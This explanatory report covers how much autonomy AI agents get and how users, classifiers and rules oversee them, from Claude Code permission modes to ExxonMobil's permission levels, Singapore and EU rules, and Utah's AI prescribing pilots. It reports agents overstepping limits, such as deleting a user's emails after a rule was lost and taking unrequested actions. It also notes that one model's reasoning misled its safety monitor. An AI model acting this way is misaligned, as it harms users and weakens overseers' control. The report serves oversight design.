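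Chen got a better result by having the scaffold put the rule back after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero for all seven models, even when Chen planted instructions in the session to leave the rule out of the summary. But Chen's test was easier, because its agents had to make one decision soon after reading the rule, while the email agents worked through hundreds of messages after a single reminder. Having the scaffold repeat the rule at every step, not only after a summary, would probably close part of that gap.

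To identify which instructions the scaffold should repeat, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy lasting instructions to a separate list, which the scaffold attached to every summary. The list captured more than 90% of the inserted instructions. When the researchers asked a model to choose between an action that followed the instruction and one that broke it, the model chose correctly 93 to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is little better than guessing. The list was least complete for rules about actions, such as waiting for approval, and missed about one in eight of them. A rule must also be removed from the list when the user withdraws it, or an agent told to wait will keep waiting after it has permission.

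Users can avoid relying on another model's judgement by writing the rule in a protected place themselves. In Chen's comparison of several places, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many scaffolds leave out of compaction. Compaction increased violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in an ordinary user message and by 45 when it was a memory entry in the session. So saving a rule to memory doesn't reliably protect it unless the scaffold reloads the entry in full after each summary. The rule is also unprotected if the agent can edit the file, and OpenClaw's agent writes to some of its own memory files.

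A model can break a rule even when it can see it, as Jason Lemkin found on Replit. Only enforcement outside the model removes this risk. In the simulated inbox, the delete tool worked whenever the agent called it. A scaffold could have refused every deletion until the user approved a particular list of emails, and then deleted only those. Summarizing the conversation could not remove this check, because the check isn't part of the text being summarized. Yue's agent worked by running commands on her computer, so a check on a single delete tool might not have stopped it, but a login that could read emails and not change them would have.

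Code can enforce "don't delete without approval" because a program can recognise a deletion and an approval, but it can't enforce "keep anything I might want later", which takes judgement about each email. It makes sense to enforce in code the few rules whose breach would do serious or irreversible harm, and have the scaffold repeat the others at every step. Enforcement takes some of the user's time, but Yue already wanted to read the suggestions before the agent acted.

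### An agent that remembers nothing

Starting every task with an empty history and no saved notes prevents old errors from carrying over, but it also removes the user's corrections. After the deletions, Yue's agent told her that it had written her rule into its memory and would in future show a plan and get approval before acting. Without persistent memory, the next session would begin with no record of the rule, the deletions or the apology.

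In Chen's experiment, agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, more often than agents whose sessions had gone through compaction. Most of the requests were ordinary, and the agents had no way of knowing that this particular company didn't allow them.

Forgotten refusals are a particular problem for agents that ask before they act. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent on Monday not to renew a subscription. If the agent keeps no record, it may propose the renewal again on Tuesday and every day after, until the user approves it by mistake or stops reading the requests. If the agent doesn't need approval for small payments, it may renew the subscription without asking. The scaffold could prevent both by storing the refusal and checking it before any payment, so the agent can respect it without a long history or a good summary.

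## How much autonomy users give a coding agent in practice

An agent that asks before it acts protects its user only if the user reads the requests. Much of the published evidence on whether users read them, and on how much they let an agent do without asking, is about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### From approving every step to approving none

In Claude Code, the user picks a permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. The table lists the six modes that Anthropic documents and the Feng level each one most resembles. Anthropic doesn't use Feng levels, so the matches are approximate.

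| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | Nearest Feng level |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read files and draft a plan, which the user can edit, comment on or approve | 2–3 |
| Manual | Little besides reading; most edits, commands and network access need approval | 4 |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder | 4 |
| Auto | Most actions, if a second AI model doesn't block them | 4–5 |
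| Don't ask | Reading and whatever the user approved in advance; it refuses everything else | 5 |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | 5 |

Manual mode is the hardest to place. The user has nearly as much say over each action as an operator at Feng Level 1, but is an approver because the agent decides what to propose next. The user has the same role in the last two modes, but the actions open to the agent are very different. In "don't ask" mode, the agent never waits for anyone but can do only what somebody has already listed. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access.

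In auto mode, the second model is a classifier that allows or blocks proposed actions. By default, it blocks actions such as mass deletions in cloud storage and changes to live systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

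Claude Code still asks for approval before a few dangerous deletions in auto and bypass modes. If a user at the terminal doesn't answer within two minutes, it refuses the deletion.

Until August 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in Manual mode unless the user had changed the setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch to auto mode for most individual and team plans, and auto mode has since become the usual starting mode on every plan. Most of the measurements below come from when approval was the default.

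### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two kinds of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is whole Claude Code sessions, which let the researchers follow an agent from the user's request to the end of its work. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to run their own agents on Claude models. This sample covers many more kinds of agent, but Anthropic can't link the calls into sessions.

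The researchers measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

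Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns for those with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and Anthropic found that it did this more often than users interrupted it. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before acting.

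On the public interface, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Across the whole sample, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Only 0.8% of actions, about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible.

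These percentages are uncertain because Claude rated the calls and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of the material. In their checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes detected involvement when there was none, so the true shares of calls with human involvement are probably lower. Claude also couldn't tell real work from safety tests, and the tests probably account for several of the riskiest groups of calls. Rating calls one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps, or a person who checks the agent's work later. The data cover only one company's models over a few months.

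Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) extends the period to April 2026 and covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. A model again did the rating. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, which concern how to carry out the work. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The agent took about eight actions per turn when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions.

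### Do experienced users still supervise?

Anthropic attributes the simultaneous rise in automatic approval and interruptions to a change in how users supervise. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas users who have turned on automatic approval have to interrupt to stop it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight and that many seem to be monitoring actively.

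The explanation is plausible, but interruptions would rise for the same reason even if people supervised less overall. A rough calculation suggests that the new interruptions may not make up for the lost refusals. Users refuse about 3% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. If five actions in a turn needed approval, and refusals were independent, a user would refuse at least one in about 14% of turns (1 − 0.97⁵). Experienced users interrupted only 9% of turns. The figure of five is an assumption and the two rates come from different months, so the comparison is only a reason to doubt that users who interrupt more are supervising as much as before.

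The curves also leave room for doubt because they are averages for groups of users, so they don't establish that the people who turned on automatic approval were the ones interrupting. The approval curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Users supplied missing context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder took the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

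*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, based on nearly 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. It analyses the Claude Code sessions separately.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
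| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced) | 3.5–5.2% |
| Agent stops to ask | More often than users interrupt | 3.0–3.2% of turns |

The turn lengths are broadly similar, but in these logs the agent asked for clarification less often than users interrupted it. The logs cover an unusual group of only 589 developers, all early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes the logging tool. Still, the difference is a reason not to rely on an agent to recognise when it needs help.

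How often an agent asks clarifying questions also depends on what its developer wants. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask them. Mythos 5's training also discouraged unnecessary questions. The stops Anthropic measured in early 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to how often later products will stop.

Baumann and colleagues' best evidence of supervision is that after about 46% of turns, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The rate was much the same whether the agent had written some of the final code or nearly all of it. Many users therefore keep supervising, but mostly by judging finished work. That is a reasonable way to supervise code, which a user can test and throw away, but it offers no protection against an action that takes effect at once, such as deleting a live database.

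### How much approval protects

When Anthropic described the design of auto mode in spring 2026, users were accepting 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%. Most requests are for harmless, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate is therefore not enough to show approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop paying attention to them. To find out whether approval protects anyone, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous and count how many of them users refuse.

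Anthropic commissioned a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands when a coding agent asks for permission. The 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

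The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the commands it missed, so combining their refusals with the classifier's blocks would have stopped 943.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they had no projects of their own at stake. Anthropic was also preparing to make auto mode the default. But developers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

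In the same survey, 76.6% also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The testers' results suggest that this extra attention may not be enough, although self-reports and a staged test are hard to compare.

The wording of a request matters as well. A developer who sees a command to run a script learns the script's name but not its contents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a survey of approval designs, finds that most requests in real products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. (Some reports had both problems.)

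Plain descriptions of an agent's actions help users supervise it, but not enough to make their approval dependable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Each request described the action in everyday language. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

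People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unwanted ones. In a second group, a model handled routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven unwanted actions, but people approved 46% of them. A third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions overall.

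Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to, and many travellers would welcome that call. Only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. Yan defines overreach relative to the assigned task, so even a welcome extra action counts as a failure. Still, the second group shows that detecting a doubtful action doesn't reliably prevent it if the person making the final decision tends to approve.

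A classifier that replaces the person can approve actions the user didn't authorise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the missed cases, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier reads the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which is a sensible precaution given how Mythos 5's reasoning misled the system that monitored it.

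Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test with paid testers, because users had chosen their own modes and the flagged sessions may not resemble the rest. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

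### Intervening instead of approving

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. It advises policymakers not to require such approval, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The low catch rate in its later test supports that advice.

A user can intervene only if they are watching, understand what the agent is doing, and have enough time to stop it. Nobody can interrupt a single call like the PocketOS deletion, so a person, a classifier or a fixed rule has to decide beforehand whether to allow such actions.

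People seem to engage more with a few meaningful decisions, such as whether to approve a plan, than with hundreds of small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Similarly, in Baumann and colleagues' logs, presenting the finished plan makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Many of these users probably disliked the approach rather than spotted a danger, so the high rejection rate doesn't mean that they would catch a harmful step.

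A developer could require the user's approval for the plan and the few irreversible actions, and let the agent make easily reversed changes on its own. This works only if the software correctly identifies which actions are irreversible and the plan is specific enough for the user to tell when the agent departs from it.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic interprets its measurements as evidence of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, just as NASA's early Mars rovers could have handled more than they used. The Decoder reports similar claims from OpenAI and from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. All three companies would profit if customers gave agents more work, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely.

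Anthropic first argues that the longest turns grew steadily, with no jump when a new model came out. If capability alone set the limit, each new model should have produced a jump, so the steady growth suggests that users' habits and the product also mattered. But it doesn't show that the longer turns went well. If we don't know whether they did, the growth is evidence only that users became more willing to let the agent run.

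The second argument is that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is better evidence that the staff could safely intervene less, because it includes results. However, Anthropic also released better models during those months, so the staff may have matched their supervision to what the models could newly do. That would not show an overhang, which requires capability that people left unused.

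Anthropic also compares turn lengths with METR's time horizon. METR estimated a 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the first figure is a person's working time and the second is the agent's, and this difference could explain the whole gap. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would do about 4.9 hours of human work in 42 minutes. The median turn is far shorter than either, but a short turn may just mean that the user wanted something small.

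Some users, however, may already give their coding agents more freedom than the results justify. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, only 59% of the code that agents produced remained in the version the user saved. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The pattern may not hold for comparable projects, because these projects may have differed in other ways and a single scanner rule produced a third of the findings. Users are also giving agents more freedom over time, as the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

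The amount of autonomy an agent can handle also seems to depend on who directs it. In Anthropic's larger data set, a prompt from someone with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 28 to 33% of the time for users with at least intermediate knowledge and 15% of the time for novices. These figures compare similar kinds of work, but they don't prove that expertise caused the difference. If it did, the same model could have less autonomy than it can handle with an accountant who knows exactly what a script must do, and more than it can handle with a beginner who can't recognise a wrong answer.

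Researchers could test the claim more directly by randomly assigning developers to different permission modes for the same real tasks, then comparing the time they spent, the quality of the work and any damage, including faults that appeared weeks later. If less supervision saved time without worse results, that would support an overhang for those tasks and users. More hidden faults would count against it, even if the developers finished more work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies propose about 25% more code changes, but those users chose the mode themselves, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

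## Permission set below capability: a company's data engineering agent

A Claude Code user can give the agent more freedom by pressing two keys. In a large company, many people depend on the systems an agent can change, so somebody has to decide beforehand how much freedom it gets. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026), written by six employees of the oil company ExxonMobil, describes how the company makes this decision.

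Zheng and colleagues rate each agent from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what the company permits it to do. They compare this to employment, where someone may be fully able to do a task and still need a manager's approval. Feng and colleagues had already treated autonomy as a design decision, but Zheng and colleagues object that the Feng scale includes no procedure for making that decision.

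| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What the agent may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return a result when called | Carry out one small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that people have defined | Carry out a series of steps under supervision, if a person approves each action, can undo it, or has another way to limit the harm |
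| 4 | Turn an open-ended goal into a plan and complete it | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for single actions, even irreversible ones |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Make and carry out decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

(The A levels are unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy grades, A.0 to A.5.)

Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. The bottom of the permission scale is slightly out of order, because an A1 agent carries out small tasks while an A2 agent only gives advice. Lowering an agent from A2 to A1 could therefore let it act again, though only on one task at a time.

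### From ceiling to permission

The procedure has four steps:

1. Reviewers rate the capability of the complete system. The rating sets a ceiling, so a C4 system can have at most A4.
2. They ask whether the company can accept the risk at that level. They consider how much harm a mistake could do, whether people could undo it, who would answer for it and which safeguards exist.
3. If the risk is too high, they move down a level and ask again.
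4. If the risk is still too high at A1, where a person controls every step, the company has to redesign the system before using it.

If *C* is the capability level, the permission is

*A* = max { *a* ≤ *C* : the company accepts the risk at level *a* }

The result depends heavily on how much risk the company accepts. Zheng and colleagues leave that judgement to ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires, which they don't reproduce, and advise other companies to use their own. Two companies could therefore follow the procedure exactly and still give the same agent different permissions. This is partly intentional, because Zheng and colleagues think an agent's permission should never exceed the accountability its owner will accept.

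The ceiling is harder to justify for simple systems. A thermostat can safely run unattended, but it would rate C1 at best, which limits it to A1, where a system acts only when a person calls it.

### An agent that repairs drilling data

ExxonMobil collects sensor readings from its drilling operations on a data platform, and some readings go missing. When an employee asks the data engineering agent to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent divides the work among specialised agents. One locates the gap, another reads the job logs to find the cause, and a third starts a backfill job to write the missing data into the platform. The developers limited each specialised agent's reasoning to three or four steps because language models become less reliable over more steps.

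Each specialised agent rates C3. Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4, because together the agents can break a broad goal into tasks and complete them. It falls short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself or adapt.

The system's ceiling is therefore A4, but ExxonMobil permits only A3. At A4, the agent could start backfill jobs without supervision. A bad job could corrupt other processes that use the same data, degrade the data without anyone noticing, or waste a lot of computing power. At A3, a human supervisor approves consequential actions, monitors the results and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 safe enough because the agent's chains of reasoning are short, its repairs are reversible, and staff can check its output against the true state of the data.

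The claim that repairs are reversible is hard to reconcile with the warning about unnoticed errors. An engineer can restore a damaged table only after noticing the damage, and by then other people may have relied on the figures. The supervisor's approval before a job starts probably does more to prevent this than being able to undo it later.

ExxonMobil could also have chosen A2, where the agent would find gaps and suggest repairs but staff would start the jobs themselves. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a company could begin there, move to A3 as its confidence grows and its tools for undoing changes improve, and move back if conditions get worse. The agent's capability rating would stay at C4 throughout. They don't say how many successful repairs would justify moving to A3, or how many errors would justify moving back to A2. They rule out A4 because the company won't delegate that much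 on a platform its operations depend on, however capable the agent is.

ExxonMobil gave a second agent a lower permission for nearly opposite reasons. Engineers in the company's oil and gas fields have to review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. The agent searches them, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It rates C3, so it could have A3, but the company permits only A2. The agent's conclusions can't be checked against an independent record, interpreting them takes experience that nobody has written down, and a part of the wrong size can't be replaced once it is down the well.

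At A2, a mistake is only a bad recommendation, which an engineer can reject. But the advice is hard for the engineer to check because there is no independent record. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that advice from an A2 agent can make people's decisions worse.

### Two cases and no comparison

Zheng and colleagues write that the two agents "demonstrate the framework's effectiveness in managing risk". The cases show that reviewers could use the procedure to reach a decision and give reasons for it, but not whether the decisions were good. The paper has no figures on how many jobs supervisors refused, how many errors got through, or how much time the agents saved. It also doesn't compare the two ratings with a single scale or with any other method.

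Zheng and colleagues also did not test whether different reviewers would assign the same levels, though consistent ratings were one of their aims. They plan to study this as more applications go through the process. Cihon and colleagues' raters often disagreed about what an agent could do even when they could read its code, so reviewers may find it even harder to agree on whether a risk is acceptable.

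Liu and colleagues' risk classification uses autonomy as one input to determine the risk tier, whereas ExxonMobil's procedure uses risk to determine how much autonomy to permit. A reviewer who thought that damage from a bad backfill job could cascade would have to put the data agent in Liu and colleagues' highest tier. The company would then need safeguards such as third-party validation, which ExxonMobil's procedure doesn't call for.

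### When only instructions hold the agent back

Suppose ExxonMobil had chosen A2 for the data agent but applied it only by instructing the agent to recommend repairs and never start them. The agent's account could still start backfill jobs. Its official rating would be C4 for capability and A2 for permission, and neither rating would record what the account can do.

The agent will probably behave like an A2 agent most of the time, so the problem is easy to miss. Summer Yue's email agent also worked well for weeks before it deleted her emails.

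For deciding who is at fault, the permitted level is the relevant one. If the agent starts a job, A2 establishes that it went beyond its authority and that the job was not something the company had agreed to. For estimating how much damage the agent could do, the company should use the level that is actually possible. Let *E* be the highest level that the agent's access rights and the fixed code around it leave open. The possible level is then the lower of capability and access:

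*P* = min(*C*, *E*)

Here both are 4, so reviewers should ask whether they could accept this agent at A4. If they can't, they should change the account. With a read-only account, *E* falls to 2 and the permission on paper matches what the agent can do.

ExxonMobil's safeguards show how hard it can be to tell the two levels apart. Zheng and colleagues list three that are meant to keep the data agent from acting at A4: the system passes the user's identity to each tool, fixed code limits how often the agent can repeat a loop, and a log that nobody can alter records what happened. None of these alone would make a backfill job wait for approval. If the user has the right to start such jobs, the identity check would let the job through, and the log would only record it. ExxonMobil may well have a separate safeguard that holds each job until the supervisor approves it, but Zheng and colleagues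 don't describe one.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to block a forbidden tool through access controls instead of telling the agent not to use it. In a case study on OpenClaw, the assistant Yue used, it warns that agents may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in a prompt. It also recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment. ExxonMobil could tell the agent to start a job on a test copy of the platform without approval. If the job ran, the company would know that only instructions had been preventing the agent from doing this.

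### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's government launched the framework in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. IMDA has since revised it with feedback from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

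IMDA's framework describes four unnumbered degrees of human involvement, based on the Feng levels, from approving every action to only observing. It doesn't attach particular duties to each degree. Like Feng and colleagues, it treats an agent's autonomy as separate from its action space.

IMDA asks organisations that deploy agents to weigh the possible harm and its likelihood first, then give each agent only the access it needs. Every agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department responsible for it, and employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have. A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it. IMDA also wants organisations to introduce agents gradually, keep logs, tell users whom to contact about problems, and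 train staff so they can still do the work if the agent fails.

Organisations should also check whether approvers are paying attention, for example by recording how quickly they respond and how often they refuse or change an action. IMDA warns that a low rate of refusals and changes may mean people are approving requests without reading them. Occasionally planting a dangerous request, as in Anthropic's test, would be a better check.

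Some companies in IMDA's case studies have devised their own levels. The drugmaker MSD uses five levels of agency to decide how thoroughly to review an agent, and the lowest level gets a light procedure. MSD has not yet enabled the highest level. It is first building software that enforces its policies while agents run.

Dayos, which sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The same agent handles about 60% of requests with no engineer involved, prepares another 30% for an engineer to approve, and leaves the remaining 10%, such as security changes, to people. Scoring by task is more precise than giving the whole agent a single rating, which has to be strict enough for its most dangerous task. ExxonMobil may eventually do something similar, since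 Zheng and colleagues expect that some of the field agent's simpler tasks could move to A3 before the rest.

The Dayos grades are open to question, though. Password resets and access requests are in the lowest-risk group because the company considers them fully reversible. If the agent gives the wrong person access, an engineer can withdraw it later, but that person may already have read data they shouldn't see. The user who made the request confirms the agent's solution, which doesn't protect against a dishonest user. Dayos has a reviewer audit a sample of these cases every two weeks, which may be too late to prevent harm.

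### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it covers only AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It doesn't define levels of autonomy either. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". More autonomy therefore calls for more oversight, but the article doesn't specify how much.

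It is more specific about what the people in charge must be able to do. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Stopping safely could be difficult halfway through a backfill job, and a provider would probably have to require approval before irreversible actions.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control. In ExxonMobil's terms, this requirement limits the system to A2 for that decision, whatever its capability.

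Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and must build in the means of oversight or specify what the deployer should set up. The Act defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*), so someone who lets an agent sort a private inbox is not a deployer. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* cites Article 26 as requiring organisations that are deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that builds an agent for its own use, as ExxonMobil did, can be both provider and deployer.

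None of this applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Somebody will have to decide which changes are significant, as with Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates.

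In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying AI systems as high-risk, which Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes as influential but not strictly binding. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats a system's intended purpose as decisive, assesses agentic systems as a whole, and requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Adding an approver would therefore not by itself stop a system from being high-risk. ExxonMobil's data agent might not be high-risk at any permission level if repairing sensor data isn't one of the listed uses.

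*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. It advises providers to begin with a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles and the systems it connects to. The data engineering agent's list would include permission to start backfill jobs, even if its instructions told it never to do so.

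## Autonomy widened in stages: AI prescribing in Utah

Zheng and colleagues give no threshold for widening their data agent's autonomy, but Utah has set numerical thresholds for a similar decision. In October 2026 it authorised a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health, a New York company, writes first prescriptions for acne. Doctors check its work less closely as the number of patients grows.

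### From two doctors to a monthly sample

An adult in Utah who wants treatment opens Nolla's app, proves their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and sometimes a prescription (ABC News, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, 2026). The pilot covers only topical treatments (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026), and the system has to choose from a short list of them (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026). Its action space is therefore small, and it may not prescribe tablets, whatever its model concludes about a patient.

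| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The first 100 | Up to 500 | Everyone after that |
| Approval before the patient gets the prescription | Two doctors, independently | None | None |
| Review afterwards | Not needed | A doctor reviews every case, at least weekly | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Minimum length | Four weeks | Eight weeks | None stated |

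To move up a stage, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. These details come from the company's announcement, which ABC News quotes. Becker's describes the final sample as weekly, not monthly.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months from the day the system becomes available. It relaxes certain rules for Nolla without endorsing the product. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm caused by the system's output, and it can't use the relaxed rules to offer anything outside its approved proposal. All parties must consent in writing to any change to the proposal.

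### What the renewal pilot has found

Utah had already let an AI system renew existing prescriptions, in a 12-month pilot with the company Doctronic that began in January 2026. The system handles 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can extend a prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

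In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Accounts differ on when this phase ends. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* puts the threshold at the first 250 patients, whereas the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts it at the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks on about 10%. Under the patient threshold, the system could leave the first phase with hardly any record on most drugs, because 250 patients renewing one drug each would average about 1.3 renewals for each of the 192 drugs.

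After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. When its system and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, though the state judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

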